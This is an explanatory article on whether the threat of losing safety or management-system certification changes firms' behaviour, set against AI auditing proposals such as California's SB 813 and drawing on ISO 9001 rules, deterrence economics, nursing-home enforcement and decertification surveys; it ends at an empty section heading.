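# Does the threat of losing safety certification change how developers behave?

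## What is a management-system certificate, and who can take it away?

In safety certification, an outside body checks a firm, or something the firm makes, against a published standard and issues a certificate if it passes. The same body can later withdraw the certificate. People have long asked whether the prospect of losing a certificate changes how firms behave in factories and on building sites, and AI policy has made the question pressing. Many proposals for governing AI would have an independent body certify a developer or a model and withdraw the certificate if standards slip. These proposals assume that developers would work to avoid losing it.

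California's legislators have started by regulating AI auditors. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes as the first AI safety law of its kind in the United States. The law, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are AI auditors that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. The agency must also decide when to suspend or end a designation, for instance over a conflict of interest or a false statement in an audit report. Auditors can therefore lose their designation under SB 813, but the law creates no certificate for developers and doesn't require them to hire an IVO. The same day, Newsom signed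 a companion bill, AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors, as CIO Dive reported.

Certificates for AI developers are recent. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, dates from 2023. Most of what we know about the threat of losing a certificate comes from other industries, where firms have been gaining and losing them since the late 1980s. Nearly all of that experience concerns management-system certificates.

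### What the certificate covers

A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes. ISO 9001 covers quality, including how a firm finds out what its customers and the law require, controls production, handles complaints and corrects its mistakes. ISO 14001 covers environmental management, ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security, and ISO 45001, which replaced OHSAS 18001 in 2018, covers health and safety at work. The requirements are generic. ISO's *Quality management systems* (2026), the final draft of the newest ISO 9001, applies to organisations of any size, whatever they sell, so a foundry and a law firm can hold the same certificate.

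ISO 9001 applies to both foundries and law firms, so it cannot specify how much pressure a valve should withstand. Nor does ISO 14001 limit emissions; the firm chooses its own environmental objectives and has to show that it manages towards them. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint statement by ISO, which publishes the standard, and IAF, then the international association of accreditation bodies, says customers should be able to expect a certified firm to consistently deliver what they and the law require. But the certificate "does not imply that the organization is providing a superior product", and it does not ensure that every product will conform. ISO 9001 does oblige the firm to find out what the customer needs, so the old joke that a maker of concrete life jackets could get certified as long as every jacket came out the same is a bit unfair. But the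 auditor examines how the firm makes the jackets and does not test whether they float.

Certification bodies, the private auditors that issue these certificates, follow a rulebook called ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO published it as *Conformity assessment* (2015) and confirmed it after a review in 2020. Standards Malaysia's *Conformity assessment* (2017) is an identical national edition. Under these rules, a firm may not put the certification mark on its products or their packaging, because buyers might think it certifies the product itself. According to a note in the rulebook, a management-system audit is not an audit of legal compliance.

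A product safety certificate, unlike a management-system certificate, rests on evidence about the product itself. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration issues a type certificate for an aircraft design after the manufacturer has shown, through analysis and ground and flight tests, that the design meets the airworthiness rules. The Food and Drug Administration approves a high-risk medical device on evidence that the particular device is safe and effective. Private product certifiers have their own rulebook, ISO/IEC 17065. The EA Certification Committee's *EA/CC FAQs* (2014), a set of answers from Europe's association of accreditation bodies, covers it separately from management systems. For higher-risk medical devices in the European Union, however, the certifier examines both the manufacturer's quality system and the technical file on the device.

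The two kinds of certificate also differ in what happens when a company loses them. A manufacturer that loses approval for a high-risk device cannot lawfully keep selling it, but a valve maker that loses its ISO 9001 certificate can keep making and selling valves unless a customer or regulator requires the certificate.

### Who issues it, who checks the issuer, and who pays

ISO writes the standards but doesn't certify firms or accredit certifiers, as ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* explains. Certification bodies do the auditing. Accreditation bodies, usually one per country, check that the certification bodies are competent and follow ISO/IEC 17021-1. UKAS does this in Britain and Accredia in Italy. Accreditation bodies recognise one another's work across borders through Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI). According to NATA's *Communication to Regulators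 about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026), a letter from Australia's accreditation body, Global ACI took over from two older organisations on 1 January 2026. One of them was the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), whose name is still on many of the rules. A certifier can operate without accreditation, but buyers then have only its word that it is competent.

The firm pays the certification body for its audits, and the certification body pays fees to the accreditation body. The customers who rely on the certificate pay neither. ISO/IEC 17021-1 identifies payment by the client as a potential threat to impartiality, and it forbids certifiers to sell clients advice on building the system they will audit. California's legislators accepted a similar arrangement in SB 813, under which an IVO may take money from the developer it assesses, at market rates, provided that no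 part of the payment depends on the result.

Only the certification body that issued a certificate can withdraw it. It may not outsource that decision, and neither ISO nor a customer can make it. Accreditation bodies have power over certifiers, and IAF (2010) requires them to have procedures for suspending or withdrawing a certifier's accreditation. Accredia (2017) told certifiers that a firm affected by such a suspension or withdrawal has at most six months to transfer its certificate to another certification body. After that, the new certifier must treat it as a new applicant. A firm can therefore be at risk of losing its certificate because of its certifier, even when nothing is wrong with its own operations.

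### One firm through the three-year cycle

An imaginary firm that makes hydraulic valves wants an ISO 9001 certificate. It signs a contract with a certification body, which audits it in two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the firm's documents and talk to its staff to judge whether it is ready. In stage 2, they visit the site to check whether people follow the documented system and whether the system works. The firm agrees to the dates in advance and can object to an individual auditor. The auditors check only samples, perhaps twenty pressure gauges out of four hundred, and at the closing meeting they have to tell the managers that sampling leaves some uncertainty.

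A missing calibration record for one of the gauges is a minor nonconformity, because it breaks a requirement without affecting the system's ability to achieve its intended results. If nobody has calibrated any gauge for a year, the nonconformity is major, because there is serious doubt whether the valves meet their specification. Several minor nonconformities against the same requirement can also add up to a major one, since the pattern points to a failure of the system.

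How much a firm must do before it is certified depends on how its nonconformities are graded. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier only has to accept the firm's plan to correct it. For a major one, the certifier must verify that the firm has corrected it. If the certifier can't verify this within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2 before recommending certification. The firm must find the cause itself within a set time, and the auditors may not suggest a remedy. People who took no part in the audit then decide whether to certify the firm, and the three-year cycle starts on the date of that decision.

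Surveillance audits follow at least once a calendar year, the first within twelve months of certification. They take place on site but need not cover the whole system. The auditors' checks include the firm's internal audits, its handling of complaints and what it did about earlier nonconformities. If the lead auditor's conclusion is positive, the certifier can keep the certificate in force without further review. If the lead auditor finds a major nonconformity, or anything else that might lead to suspension, other competent people have to review the case. This protects firms from a hasty auditor, but it also makes acting against a certificate more work for the certifier than leaving it alone.

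Certifiers can also visit at short notice to investigate a complaint, respond to changes at the firm or follow up on a suspended client. They must explain in advance the conditions under which they would do this.

Suppose the valve maker lays off its calibration technician in the second year. The auditors record a major nonconformity, set a deadline, and find nothing changed when they check again. The suspension clause in Standards Malaysia's edition requires a certifier to suspend a client whose system has "persistently or seriously failed" to meet the requirements. The certifier must also suspend a client that refuses its regular audits or asks for a suspension. No set number of nonconformities triggers the duty, so the certifier has to judge what counts as persistent or serious.

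A suspended certificate is temporarily invalid. If the firm fixes the problem, the certifier must restore the certificate. If the firm misses the certifier's deadline, the certifier must either withdraw the certificate or reduce its scope. According to a note in the rules, suspensions should mostly not exceed six months, and some certifiers treat this as a firm limit. ALS, a testing and certification company, commits in its policy *Suspension or Withdrawal or Scope Reduction* to withdrawing any certificate whose suspension it cannot lift in that time. Including the time allowed for correction before the suspension, the valve maker could easily have most of a year between the first bad audit and the loss of its certificate.

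Scope reduction is a milder outcome and matters most for large firms. If the valve maker had two plants and only one was failing, the certifier could remove that plant from the certificate and leave the other certified.

After a withdrawal, the firm must stop advertising its certification, and it can appeal to people at the certifier who took no part in the audit or the decision. The certifier must tell anyone who asks whether a given certificate is valid, but most of what it learned in the audit stays confidential. A customer can therefore learn that a certificate is no longer valid without learning why.

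If the certificate is still in force in its third year, the firm goes through recertification, an audit of the whole system that also reviews the firm's record over the cycle. The firm must correct any major nonconformity, and the certifier must verify the correction, before the certificate expires. The certifier cannot extend the certificate to allow more time. It can restore an expired certificate within six months if the firm and the auditors finish the outstanding work. After that, the firm needs at least a new stage 2 audit.

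### Revocation and lapse

Revocation means the certifier withdraws a certificate for cause and against the holder's wishes, as with the valve maker that let its gauges drift and did nothing during the suspension. A lapse means the certificate ends because the holder chose not to renew it. For example, a valve maker whose gauges are in perfect order might lose the one customer that asked for ISO 9001, decide not to pay for the next audit, and let its certificate run out.

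Both firms were decertified, a term that covers any loss of a certificate, but an auditor penalised only the first. If a tenth of a country's certificates disappeared in a year, auditors might have been strict, or customers might have stopped asking for certificates. Most published counts of lost certificates do not separate these causes.

Certifiers' own records can also mix forced and voluntary exits. BSI (2016), the British standards and certification company, lists failure to resolve major nonconformities and a client's request to leave under a single heading, as grounds for withdrawal. A firm that expects its certificate to be revoked can ask to leave first, and its departure then looks voluntary. If a firm runs out of time to fix a major nonconformity at recertification, its certificate expires, just as it would if the firm had lost interest.

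A firm in difficulty may also try to move to another certifier. A bad audit does not rule this out, since Accredia's circular mentions outstanding major nonconformities as a reason for the new certifier to visit before accepting a transfer. But the firm has to move before its certificate is suspended, because a certifier may not accept a certificate that it knows to be suspended, according to a summary of the rules by IAS (2021), an American accreditation body. The old certifier may occasionally be at fault. UKAS's *IAF MD2* (2020) tells clients where to complain if the certifier they are leaving suspends or withdraws their certificate without cause. A withdrawal without cause is not evidence of bad conduct by the firm.

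Firms can also lose certificates when a standard is revised. ISO published a new edition of ISO 9001 on 16 September 2026, and Global ACI (2026) set a three-year transition period. DNV, a large certifier, says certificates to the 2015 edition will expire after 30 September 2029. NSAI's *I.S. EN ISO 14001 Transition Policy*, from Ireland's standards authority, gives April 2029 as the expected deadline for the new ISO 14001. Some firms will decide the transition is not worth the trouble and let their certificates end in 2029, and a simple count of lost certificates will not distinguish these from the ones auditors took away.

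## What would make the threat of losing a certificate work?

If the managers of the valve maker care only about money, they will compare the cost of keeping every gauge calibrated with the cost of risking the certificate, and choose the smaller. The economist Gary Becker (1974) applied this reasoning to offences of every kind, from murder to tax evasion, in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. He argued that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from anything else they could do with the same time and money, so offenders may have the same motives as other people but face different costs and benefits.

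Becker used a single probability, the chance of conviction. For certificates it helps to split this in two, because an auditor may find a failing and the certifier may still leave the certificate in place. A firm that weighs only costs will then follow the standard when

p × r × L > C

The table explains the four quantities, with invented values for the valve maker.

| Quantity | Meaning | Valve maker | Evidence that bears on it |
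|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance in a given year that auditors find the failing | 0.5 | How often audits catch failings that exist |
| r | Chance that a finding leads to revocation | 0.05 | What certifiers do after a bad audit |
| L | Everything the firm would lose through revocation, including later years' business | $20m | What happens to firms that lose certificates |
| C | Yearly cost of following the standard in daily work, beyond the cost of the paperwork | $2m | What firms spend, and how many settle for the paperwork |

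If the managers ignore the standard, their expected loss is 0.5 × 0.05 × $20m, or $0.5m a year. Following it would cost them $2m, so they let the gauges drift. The threat would work if the certifier revoked after more than one finding in five (r above 0.2) instead of one in twenty. Better auditing alone would not be enough, because even if auditors caught the failing every year, the expected loss would be only $1m. With p and r unchanged, L would have to be more than $80m.

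The same weak threat would still work on a firm that could follow the standard for $400,000 a year. A certificate can therefore keep some firms compliant while having no effect on those for which compliance is expensive, and these may be the firms whose behavior customers most want to change.

### Why a harsher penalty can deter less

L looks like the easiest of the four quantities to raise. A government can make a certificate far more valuable by requiring it for public contracts, whereas raising p means paying for more audits. Becker analyzed the equivalent choice for ordinary crime. If offenders are indifferent to risk, only the product of probability and punishment matters, so the state can save money by catching very few people and punishing them severely. The argument is stronger if offenders dislike risk, because a small chance of ruin worries them more than a large chance of a modest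 fine with the same expected loss.

Becker also saw a flaw in this argument, since judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very high. Andreoni (1991) modelled this problem in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*. In the model, when a court must be sure beyond reasonable doubt, the chance of conviction falls as the penalty rises, so setting the maximum penalty for every offence may encourage crime.

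The same can happen with certificates. Suppose a new rule doubles the valve maker's L to $40m. Because revocation could now close the plant and the client will fight it, the certifier revokes after only one finding in fifty. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.02 × $40m, or $0.4m, which is less than before the rule. Doubling L strengthens the threat only if r falls by less than half.

There is good evidence that people hold back from imposing severe penalties. Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018), in *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts*, studied a century of trials at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. England abolished the death penalty for different offences at different times, so they could compare offences that had just stopped being capital with others. The chance of conviction rose by 22 percentage points after abolition and stayed higher, according to the American Economic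 Association's summary of the research, *Fitting the punishment to the crime* (2018). When the American Revolution stopped Britain from shipping convicts across the Atlantic, convictions rose by about 5 points, but this estimate is less secure because it is a before-and-after comparison in wartime. Few penalties are as extreme as hanging, so the 22-point figure should not be applied to auditors. But the jurors held back even though they had no financial interest in acquitting anyone.

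American nursing homes are a closer match. They needed certification to receive money from Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes that paid about half of the country's nursing home costs. *Medicare and Medicaid* (1987), a report by the congressional audit agency GAO, covered a period when taking certification away was the only federal sanction. Nationwide, 41% of skilled nursing facilities had failed at least one of the requirements most likely to affect health and safety in three consecutive inspections.

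GAO examined 26 homes in detail, most chosen because they had several repeated failings. On 26 occasions, at 15 of these homes, inspectors found problems serious enough to end certification unless the home corrected them. Three of these findings led to the loss of certification, which puts r at about 0.12. In 21 cases the home made sufficient corrections in time, and seven of the 15 homes had serious problems again at a later inspection. All three homes that lost certification regained it within 62 to 210 days, so L was smaller than it appeared. One state treated a returning home as a new applicant with no history, although its owner and operator had not changed.

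Under the rules, a home with certain repeated failings was supposed to lose certification unless it could justify them. GAO found 49 inspections where officials should have asked for a justification, and they had not obtained an adequate one in any of them. Officials generally said the penalty was too severe for most repeated failings, and some doubted it would survive an appeal.

The homes could also wait for an inspection and then fix whatever the inspectors found, which was cheaper than either complying or taking the risk. The valve maker could do the same. Suppose correcting the gauges after a bad audit costs $2m, as much as a year of proper calibration. A firm that waits pays this only in the years when the auditors catch it, on average $1m a year, and never loses its certificate because it always corrects the gauges in time. As long as correction carries no penalty, waiting is cheaper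 than complying whenever p is below 1, however large L is.

### Graduated sanctions

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, argued that regulators should have a range of penalties and escalate step by step. Their example starts with persuasion, followed by a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the licence and finally revocation. They drew these steps as a pyramid, widest at the bottom, because most enforcement happens through persuasion and regulators should rarely need the penalties at the top.

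A regulator whose only penalty is revocation often can't use it. Ayres and Braithwaite gave the example of taking a television station off the air, which would be politically impossible for anything but an extraordinary offence. Firms know this, so the threat has little credibility. A regulator that also has smaller penalties can respond to each offence with one the public will accept. Escalating penalties also remove the advantage of delaying compliance, because a firm that holds out faces a bigger penalty and more inspections the next time.

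They combined the pyramid with tit-for-tat, a strategy from game theory. The regulator begins by cooperating, punishes a firm that cheats, and forgives it once it reforms. They thought this would suit both kinds of manager, since it makes cheating unprofitable for those who care only about money and does not insult those who already want to do the right thing.

Certifiers cannot issue fines, but they already have some penalties short of revocation, such as recording nonconformities, suspending certificates and reducing their scope. Such a penalty can matter a good deal. Suppose the valve maker's certifier still revokes after one finding in twenty but also suspends after half of its findings, and each suspension costs the firm $7m in delayed orders. The expected loss is now 0.5 × (0.5 × $7m + 0.05 × $20m), or $2.25m, which is enough to make the firm calibrate its gauges even though r and L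 are unchanged.

The best numbers on escalation come from air pollution. Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency can class a plant as a high priority violator, which brings more inspections and higher fines until the plant fixes its violations. In the working paper *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018) describe a Texas refinery that became a high priority violator in 2011 after a leak. It received double the usual fine for another release in 2012, and lost the status in 2013 after making two investments in pollution control. Using records for nearly every plant in the most polluting industries, they estimated that the status itself cost a plant the equivalent of a $10,900 fine every quarter.

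Blundell and colleagues then simulated a system in which fines did not escalate. In the published version, they estimated that pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same, or that fines would have to rise by 519% to hold the damage constant. These figures come from a model of how plants respond, since nobody has switched escalation off. In the working paper's simulations, making fines escalate faster than they already do had little effect.

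Adding milder penalties does not solve the problem if officials are reluctant to use those too. After the 1987 report, Congress gave nursing home regulators fines and other intermediate sanctions. In 1999 GAO found that most of the sanctions regulators initiated never took effect. About 40% of homes with serious problems at the start of its study period, 1995 to 1998, had them again at the end. Regulators responded by requiring immediate sanctions for homes that repeatedly harmed residents, but GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2007) found that some homes kept doing so. The law allowed fines of up to $10,000 a day, but officials generally kept them to $200 or less, partly for fear of bankrupting homes, according to California Healthline's *Report Finds Federal Penalties for Nursing Homes Inadequate*.

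Ayres and Braithwaite also thought that a more severe top penalty would make the gentle methods at the bottom work better. They cited a study of 96 Australian agencies, which identified a group that had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. The central bank, for example, could take over other banks but usually relied on persuasion. But the study could not measure whether these agencies achieved more than the others, and Braithwaite had earlier called the idea tentative and in need of fieldwork in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*. The enforcement pyramid became very popular anyway. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, suggested that it appeals to practitioners partly because it endorses the professional autonomy they want.

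The Australian agencies do show why a low count of revocations is hard to interpret. The count would be zero if the threat worked perfectly and every firm complied, but it would also be zero if certifiers never revoked, whatever they found. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what happened to firms with serious failings, which is why r is a share of findings rather than of all certificates.

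### Leaving, auditors' incentives and other motives

Most management-system certificates are voluntary, unlike a refinery's obligations under the Clean Air Act, so a firm that finds a standard too expensive can give up its certificate. Suppose another valve maker would also have to spend $2m a year to follow ISO 9001, but its certificate brings in only $1.5m a year in extra profit. It will keep the certificate and neglect its gauges if its certifier is lax, and give it up if the certifier becomes strict. No value of p or r will make it calibrate the gauges. Stricter enforcement would therefore make the remaining certificate holders look better on average, even if no firm had improved.

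A firm can also limit L by letting its certificate lapse before the certifier revokes it, which avoids the embarrassment of revocation. But if a buyer, regulator or platform shuts out firms without the certificate, a firm that leaves loses nearly as much as one whose certificate is revoked. Even the nursing homes, which depended heavily on public money, had some ability to leave first. One of the 26 that GAO examined kept its certification through administrative and court appeals and then withdrew voluntarily.

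The formula also treats r as a fixed number, although it depends on the certifier's decision. A certifier that revokes a certificate loses a paying client and may face an appeal. If it lets a failing client keep the certificate and somebody notices, it could lose its own accreditation and its reputation with buyers. It will tend to revoke when that risk outweighs the losses from revoking. Certifiers could well be more reluctant to revoke than London jurors were to convict, because a certifier that holds back keeps its fees, while the jurors gained nothing by acquitting.

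Finally, many firms comply for reasons that have little to do with p, r or L. They may act from habit, because their engineers would be ashamed of bad work, or because they fear a lawsuit over a burst valve. Becker allowed for this by making the number of offences a person commits depend partly on their willingness to break the law. Braithwaite, who interviewed managers and followed inspectors around nursing homes, treated such motives as central. Homes often agreed to expensive changes even where the authorities never prosecuted anyone, and managers explained that it was the law or that the inspector was right about what the residents needed.

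Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls during the Second World War, estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably obey too, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible. Ayres and Braithwaite quoted this estimate, but it was an administrator's impression from one wartime agency, so the percentages are not a sound basis for predicting what certified firms will do. If it is even roughly right, a revocation affects many more firms than the one that loses its certificate, because honest firms want to know that their competitors aren't getting away with cheating.

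Outside checks can also change who wins an argument inside a firm. One nursing home administrator told Braithwaite's team that without inspectors "we'd have no power with the proprietor". Safety directors at coal mines would quietly point inspectors towards problems that head office had refused to pay to fix. A calibration technician at the valve maker could likewise use the annual audit to get a budget for the gauges, even if the managers thought there was almost no chance of revocation.

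## How often do firms lose certificates, and why?

The usual figure for lost certificates worldwide is about 60,000 a year, and it covers only ISO 9001. *A survey on ISO 9001 decertified companies* (Delfino, Peixinho and colleagues, 2023) puts the average at 60,132, or about 18% of the firms due to renew in a given year. A certificate lasts three years, so about a third of holders come up for renewal each year, roughly 330,000 firms according to *ISO 9001 maintenance, decertification and recertification* (Camango and Cândido, 2023).

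The 18% is easy to misread because firms can also lose their certificates in the first or second year of the cycle, and the 60,000 presumably includes those losses. It is simpler to compare losses with all certificates. ISO counted 1,079,647 ISO 9001 certificates in 2011, so about 5.6% were lost in a year. At that rate, about sixteen of every hundred certified firms would lose their certificates over a full cycle.

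The 60,000 figure is also old. *Reasons for Decertification of ISO 9001* (Simon and Kafel, 2018) notes that ISO's withdrawal counts by country stop at 2011. Papers from 2023 still quote the figure as the latest available. It probably describes the years around 2010, when much of Europe was in a financial crisis.

### What the counts include

ISO relied on certifiers to report how many certificates they had withdrawn, and some certifiers counted firms that had never left the scheme. In its 2003 survey, ISO explained that when firms moved from the 1994 edition of ISO 9001 to the 2000 edition, some certifiers withdrew the old certificates and reported them as withdrawals.

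Something similar may have happened in Poland. Polish withdrawals rose from 387 in 2008 to 1,782 in 2009, then fell to 1,268 in 2010 and 495 in 2011. Simon and Kafel think the financial crisis had a significant impact on certification, and it probably did. But ISO also published a new edition of ISO 9001 in November 2008, so some of the 1,782 firms in 2009 may have exchanged one certificate for another.

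Firms that change certifier can also be wrongly counted as losses. Simon and Kafel obtained records from the customer retention department of one of Poland's largest certifiers, which had asked 168 departing clients in 2012 and 2013 why they were leaving. Of these, 38 were moving to another certifier and keeping ISO 9001. If the same share of the losses reported worldwide were firms changing certifier, the 60,000 would include about 13,600 firms that still had a certificate, and the yearly loss would be nearer 4.3% than 5.6%. One certifier in one country is weak evidence for a worldwide correction, but counting these firms as losses can only overstate the rate.

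More recent ISO figures give only the number of valid certificates, which can rise even as thousands of firms leave. The totals are also unreliable. ISO (2017) counted 1,106,356 ISO 9001 certificates at the end of 2016 and warned that the number of participating certifiers varies from year to year. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a certifier's summary, gives 837,978 certificates for 2023 and 1,474,118 for 2024, a 76% rise that is too large to be believable as growth. Kline's *ISO 9001 Certification Number* points out that China did not report for 2023, which probably explains much of the increase.

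The data source has also changed. The 2024 figures come from IAF CertSearch, an online database to which certifiers upload their certificates. *Activation of CertSearch Account* (2024), from the British accreditation body UKAS, reminded certifiers that uploading had become mandatory. Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, does not enforce the rule, and its *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* warns certifiers that uploading voluntarily may even breach accreditation law. IAF CertSearch (2025) now offers the survey's totals from 1993 to 2024 as interactive charts, but a dip could mean that firms left or that certifiers didn't report.

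Earlier years have similar gaps. Mesopartner reports that important certifiers in countries including Japan, Korea, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States did not take part in the 2019 survey. It also reports that some certifiers used to confuse certificates with sites. The difference is large, since 1.47 million certificates covered 2.32 million sites in 2024. ISO (2021) lists certificate and site counts side by side.

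The European totals for 2011 show how hard it is to calculate a loss rate from these counts. Simon and Kafel give 530,039 certificates for 2010 and 459,367 for 2011, a drop of about 70,700. If every certifier reported in both years, at least that many European certificates must have ended in 2011, which is more than the supposed worldwide average. Either 2011 was an exceptionally bad year or some certifiers didn't report. A fair guess for the years around 2010 is a loss rate of 4% to 6% a year, but there is no good figure for today.

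### The reasons firms give

Simon and Kafel's 130 remaining firms had all left ISO 9001 voluntarily. The certifier's employee had asked them one open question, and the researchers sorted the answers, assigning one reason to each firm. Delfino and colleagues drew a random sample of 83 from the 237 Portuguese firms that had lost ISO 9001 in 2015, according to the national accreditation body. In early 2018 they got 27 usable answers to an anonymous online questionnaire, which let firms choose any number of reasons from a list. Podrecca, Sartor and Nassimbeni (2025), in *Decertification from international management standards*, reviewed 54 studies of firms leaving ISO 9001 and other schemes, and counted how many studies mentioned each reason.

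| Reason | Simon and Kafel: 130 Polish firms, one reason each | Delfino and colleagues: 27 Portuguese firms, several reasons each | Podrecca and colleagues: studies out of 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, or too little benefit for the cost | 20 (15%) | 16 (59%) | 25 |
| Financial trouble | 48 (37%) | 10 (37%), as "economic crisis" | No separate count |
| Customers no longer ask, or the certificate no longer helps sales | 9 (7%) | 1 (4%) | 23 |
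| Benefits already absorbed | No separate count | 3 (11%), as "just a minimum requirement" | 7 |
| Reorganisation | 7 (5%) | 5 (19%) | 6 |
| Failing the standard | Revoked firms left out | 8 (30%) | No separate count |

The first two rows overlap. A firm that can't pay its suppliers will say it left because of financial trouble, and a slightly healthier one will say the certificate wasn't worth the money, but both are cutting an expense they could have afforded in a good year. Poland and Portugal were also going through hard times, so firms there probably mention money more than they would in a boom. Podrecca and colleagues' column counts papers, so it shows what researchers have written about and is weak evidence of how many firms left for each reason.

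The last row depends heavily on who asks the firms. A quality manager on the phone with the certifier's retention department has little reason to volunteer that the firm would have failed its next audit. In the anonymous Portuguese questionnaire, 8 of 27 firms ticked non-compliance with the standard, 9 said staff had not followed documented procedures, and 11 said their procedures were out of date.

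Polish and Portuguese firms rarely mentioned customers, but according to Delfino and colleagues, Chiarini (2019) found that firms mostly give up certification because their customers have lost interest in it. Chiarini combined a survey with the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts answers questions in several rounds. Camango and Cândido add that the study also cited uncommitted managers, a lack of improvement measures and cost. The Polish firms that complained the certificate added no value may have meant something similar, since much of that value comes from customers.

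When no customer asks for a certificate, L is close to zero, and the threat of revocation has little effect because the firm was already thinking of dropping it. The certificates that firms give up voluntarily are therefore mostly ones they had little fear of losing. Firms that still hold certificates should on average have more to lose, which is one reason not to judge the strength of the threat from the firms that left.

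Two other surveys compared firms that kept their certificates with firms that lost them or were thinking of leaving. *Why firms lose their ISO 9001 certification* (Cândido, Coelho and Peixinho, 2021) describes the earlier one, Lo and Chang's (2007) survey of 171 Taiwanese firms, 11 of which had lost their certificates. The firms that stayed had a better opinion of certification's effects on their quality awareness, documentation, defect rates, complaints and image. Most of the other comparisons showed no significant difference, which is unsurprising with only 11 firms in one group. The survey also measured opinions, and a firm may well think less of certification after losing its certificate.

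Ferreira and Cândido (2021), in *Factors influencing firm propensity for ISO 9001 withdrawal*, surveyed 221 firms that were still certified and modelled what made them inclined to leave. Firms were more inclined to leave if they had found the certificate hard to get, if it had brought them few benefits with customers, and if they expected to do well without it. These answers are weaker evidence of why firms leave than actual withdrawals would be, since many firms that complain about a certificate keep renewing it.

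*A longitudinal exploratory study of ISO 9001 certification abandonment* covers what firms did over eight years, but it includes only 22 firms, all small heating companies in Poland. They had wanted ISO 9001 mainly to become better known and win customers. Those that gave it up blamed a lack of time and a doubtful return on the cost, although 53% later thought that leaving had largely been a mistake. Clougherty and Grajek (2023), included in Camango and Cândido's review, found that firms making radical innovations were more likely to drop ISO 9001 than firms improving existing products step by step.

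The explanation most flattering to firms is that they leave because they have absorbed the benefits, and what they do afterwards gives it some support. Five of the studies that Podrecca and colleagues reviewed describe firms that kept all their certified practices, eight describe firms that kept some, and four describe firms that kept none. Firms that kept some tended to keep staff training, continuity planning and checks that particular customers wanted, and to drop internal audits, detailed records and supplier monitoring, which an outsider would need to check the remaining practices.

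### Do weak results push firms out?

Several of these explanations imply that firms leave because certification did not pay. Cândido and colleagues tested this with company accounts instead of questionnaires. They found usable accounts for 278 of the 719 Portuguese firms that first gained ISO 9001 certification in 2008. When the first renewal came due in 2011, 255 of these kept the certificate and 23 lost it.

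The researchers ran an event study of certification, matching each firm with others of similar size and profitability that did not gain a certificate in 2008. They then compared how performance changed between 2007 and each of the next three years. If disappointing results lead firms to give up certification, the 23 should have gained less from it than the 255. The two groups did not differ significantly in return on assets, return on sales or sales growth, and two other ways of matching firms gave the same result. Cândido and colleagues concluded that poor results are unlikely to be the main reason firms lose certificates, and that the decision to renew is economically irrelevant.

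Twenty-three firms are too few to support a conclusion that strong. Between 2007 and 2008, the median firm that later lost its certificate outgrew its matches in sales by 17 percentage points, while the median firm that kept its certificate trailed its matches by about 2 points. Even this 19-point gap had a p-value of 0.19, so chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about one time in five. The sample is also too small to support a strong conclusion about profits. Judging from the published p-values, the test would have missed a real gap of two points in return on assets about half the time, and that is a large gap when the average firm in the sample earned only 5.6% on its assets in 2007.

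The test also excluded 441 of the 719 firms, because it needed several years of accounts and the database did not contain those firms or lacked the figures. The excluded firms would include those that went bankrupt soon after certification, which are the most likely to have lost their certificates for financial reasons. This may be why only 8% of the sample lost the certificate at the first renewal, compared with 18% worldwide. Alič (2014) surveyed 291 firms in Slovenia that had lost ISO 9001 and found that up to 45% closed within the four-year study period, so financial trouble was plainly common among them.

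### How many certificates do certifiers revoke?

None of these studies separates revocations from lapses. The 23 Portuguese firms could have left, failed an audit or gone out of business. The 8 firms that told Delfino and colleagues about non-compliance are the closest to a count of revocations, but some of them may have left before an auditor could act. With only 27 answers, the true share of non-compliant firms among those that lost certificates in 2015 could be between about 15% and 50%.

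National registers don't reliably show how often firms lose certificates. Delfino and colleagues reached 64 of the Portuguese firms listed as having lost their certificates in 2015, and 6 said they had not. Totals published by the owners of other schemes are just as hard to interpret. Podrecca and colleagues cite 2,000 former and 9,500 current members of B Corp, a certification for socially responsible companies, but don't say how many of the former members were expelled. Only 4 of the 54 studies they cover mention trouble with auditors or certifiers, and the complaints were about superficial inspections, burdensome demands, a lack of support and a shortage of auditors.

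Without the split between revocations and other losses, any estimate of r is close to guesswork. Suppose auditors find a serious failing at one in ten certified firms each year (an invented figure). In 2011 that would have been about 108,000 firms. If all 60,000 losses were revocations that followed such findings, r would be 0.56. If 30% were, as the Portuguese answers might suggest, r would be 0.17, and if 5% were, it would be 0.03. The valve maker calibrates its gauges only if r is above 0.2, so the published total doesn't show whether the threat is strong enough to change its behavior.

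Counting formal revocations would still miss part of the effect. In an earlier paper (2016), Cândido and colleagues listed the belief that the certifier will not renew as one reason firms give up certificates, and the records show these departures as lapses. To measure the threat's effect properly, a researcher would have to follow firms with serious findings against them and see whether each one corrected the failing, gave up its certificate, lost it or carried on as before.

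GAO could do this for 26 nursing homes because it had access to the inspection records. Certifiers have similar records but keep most of them confidential. Simon and Kafel got data from inside a certifier, but they left out any firm whose certificate it had revoked and did not report how many there were.

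## What does losing a certificate cost a firm?

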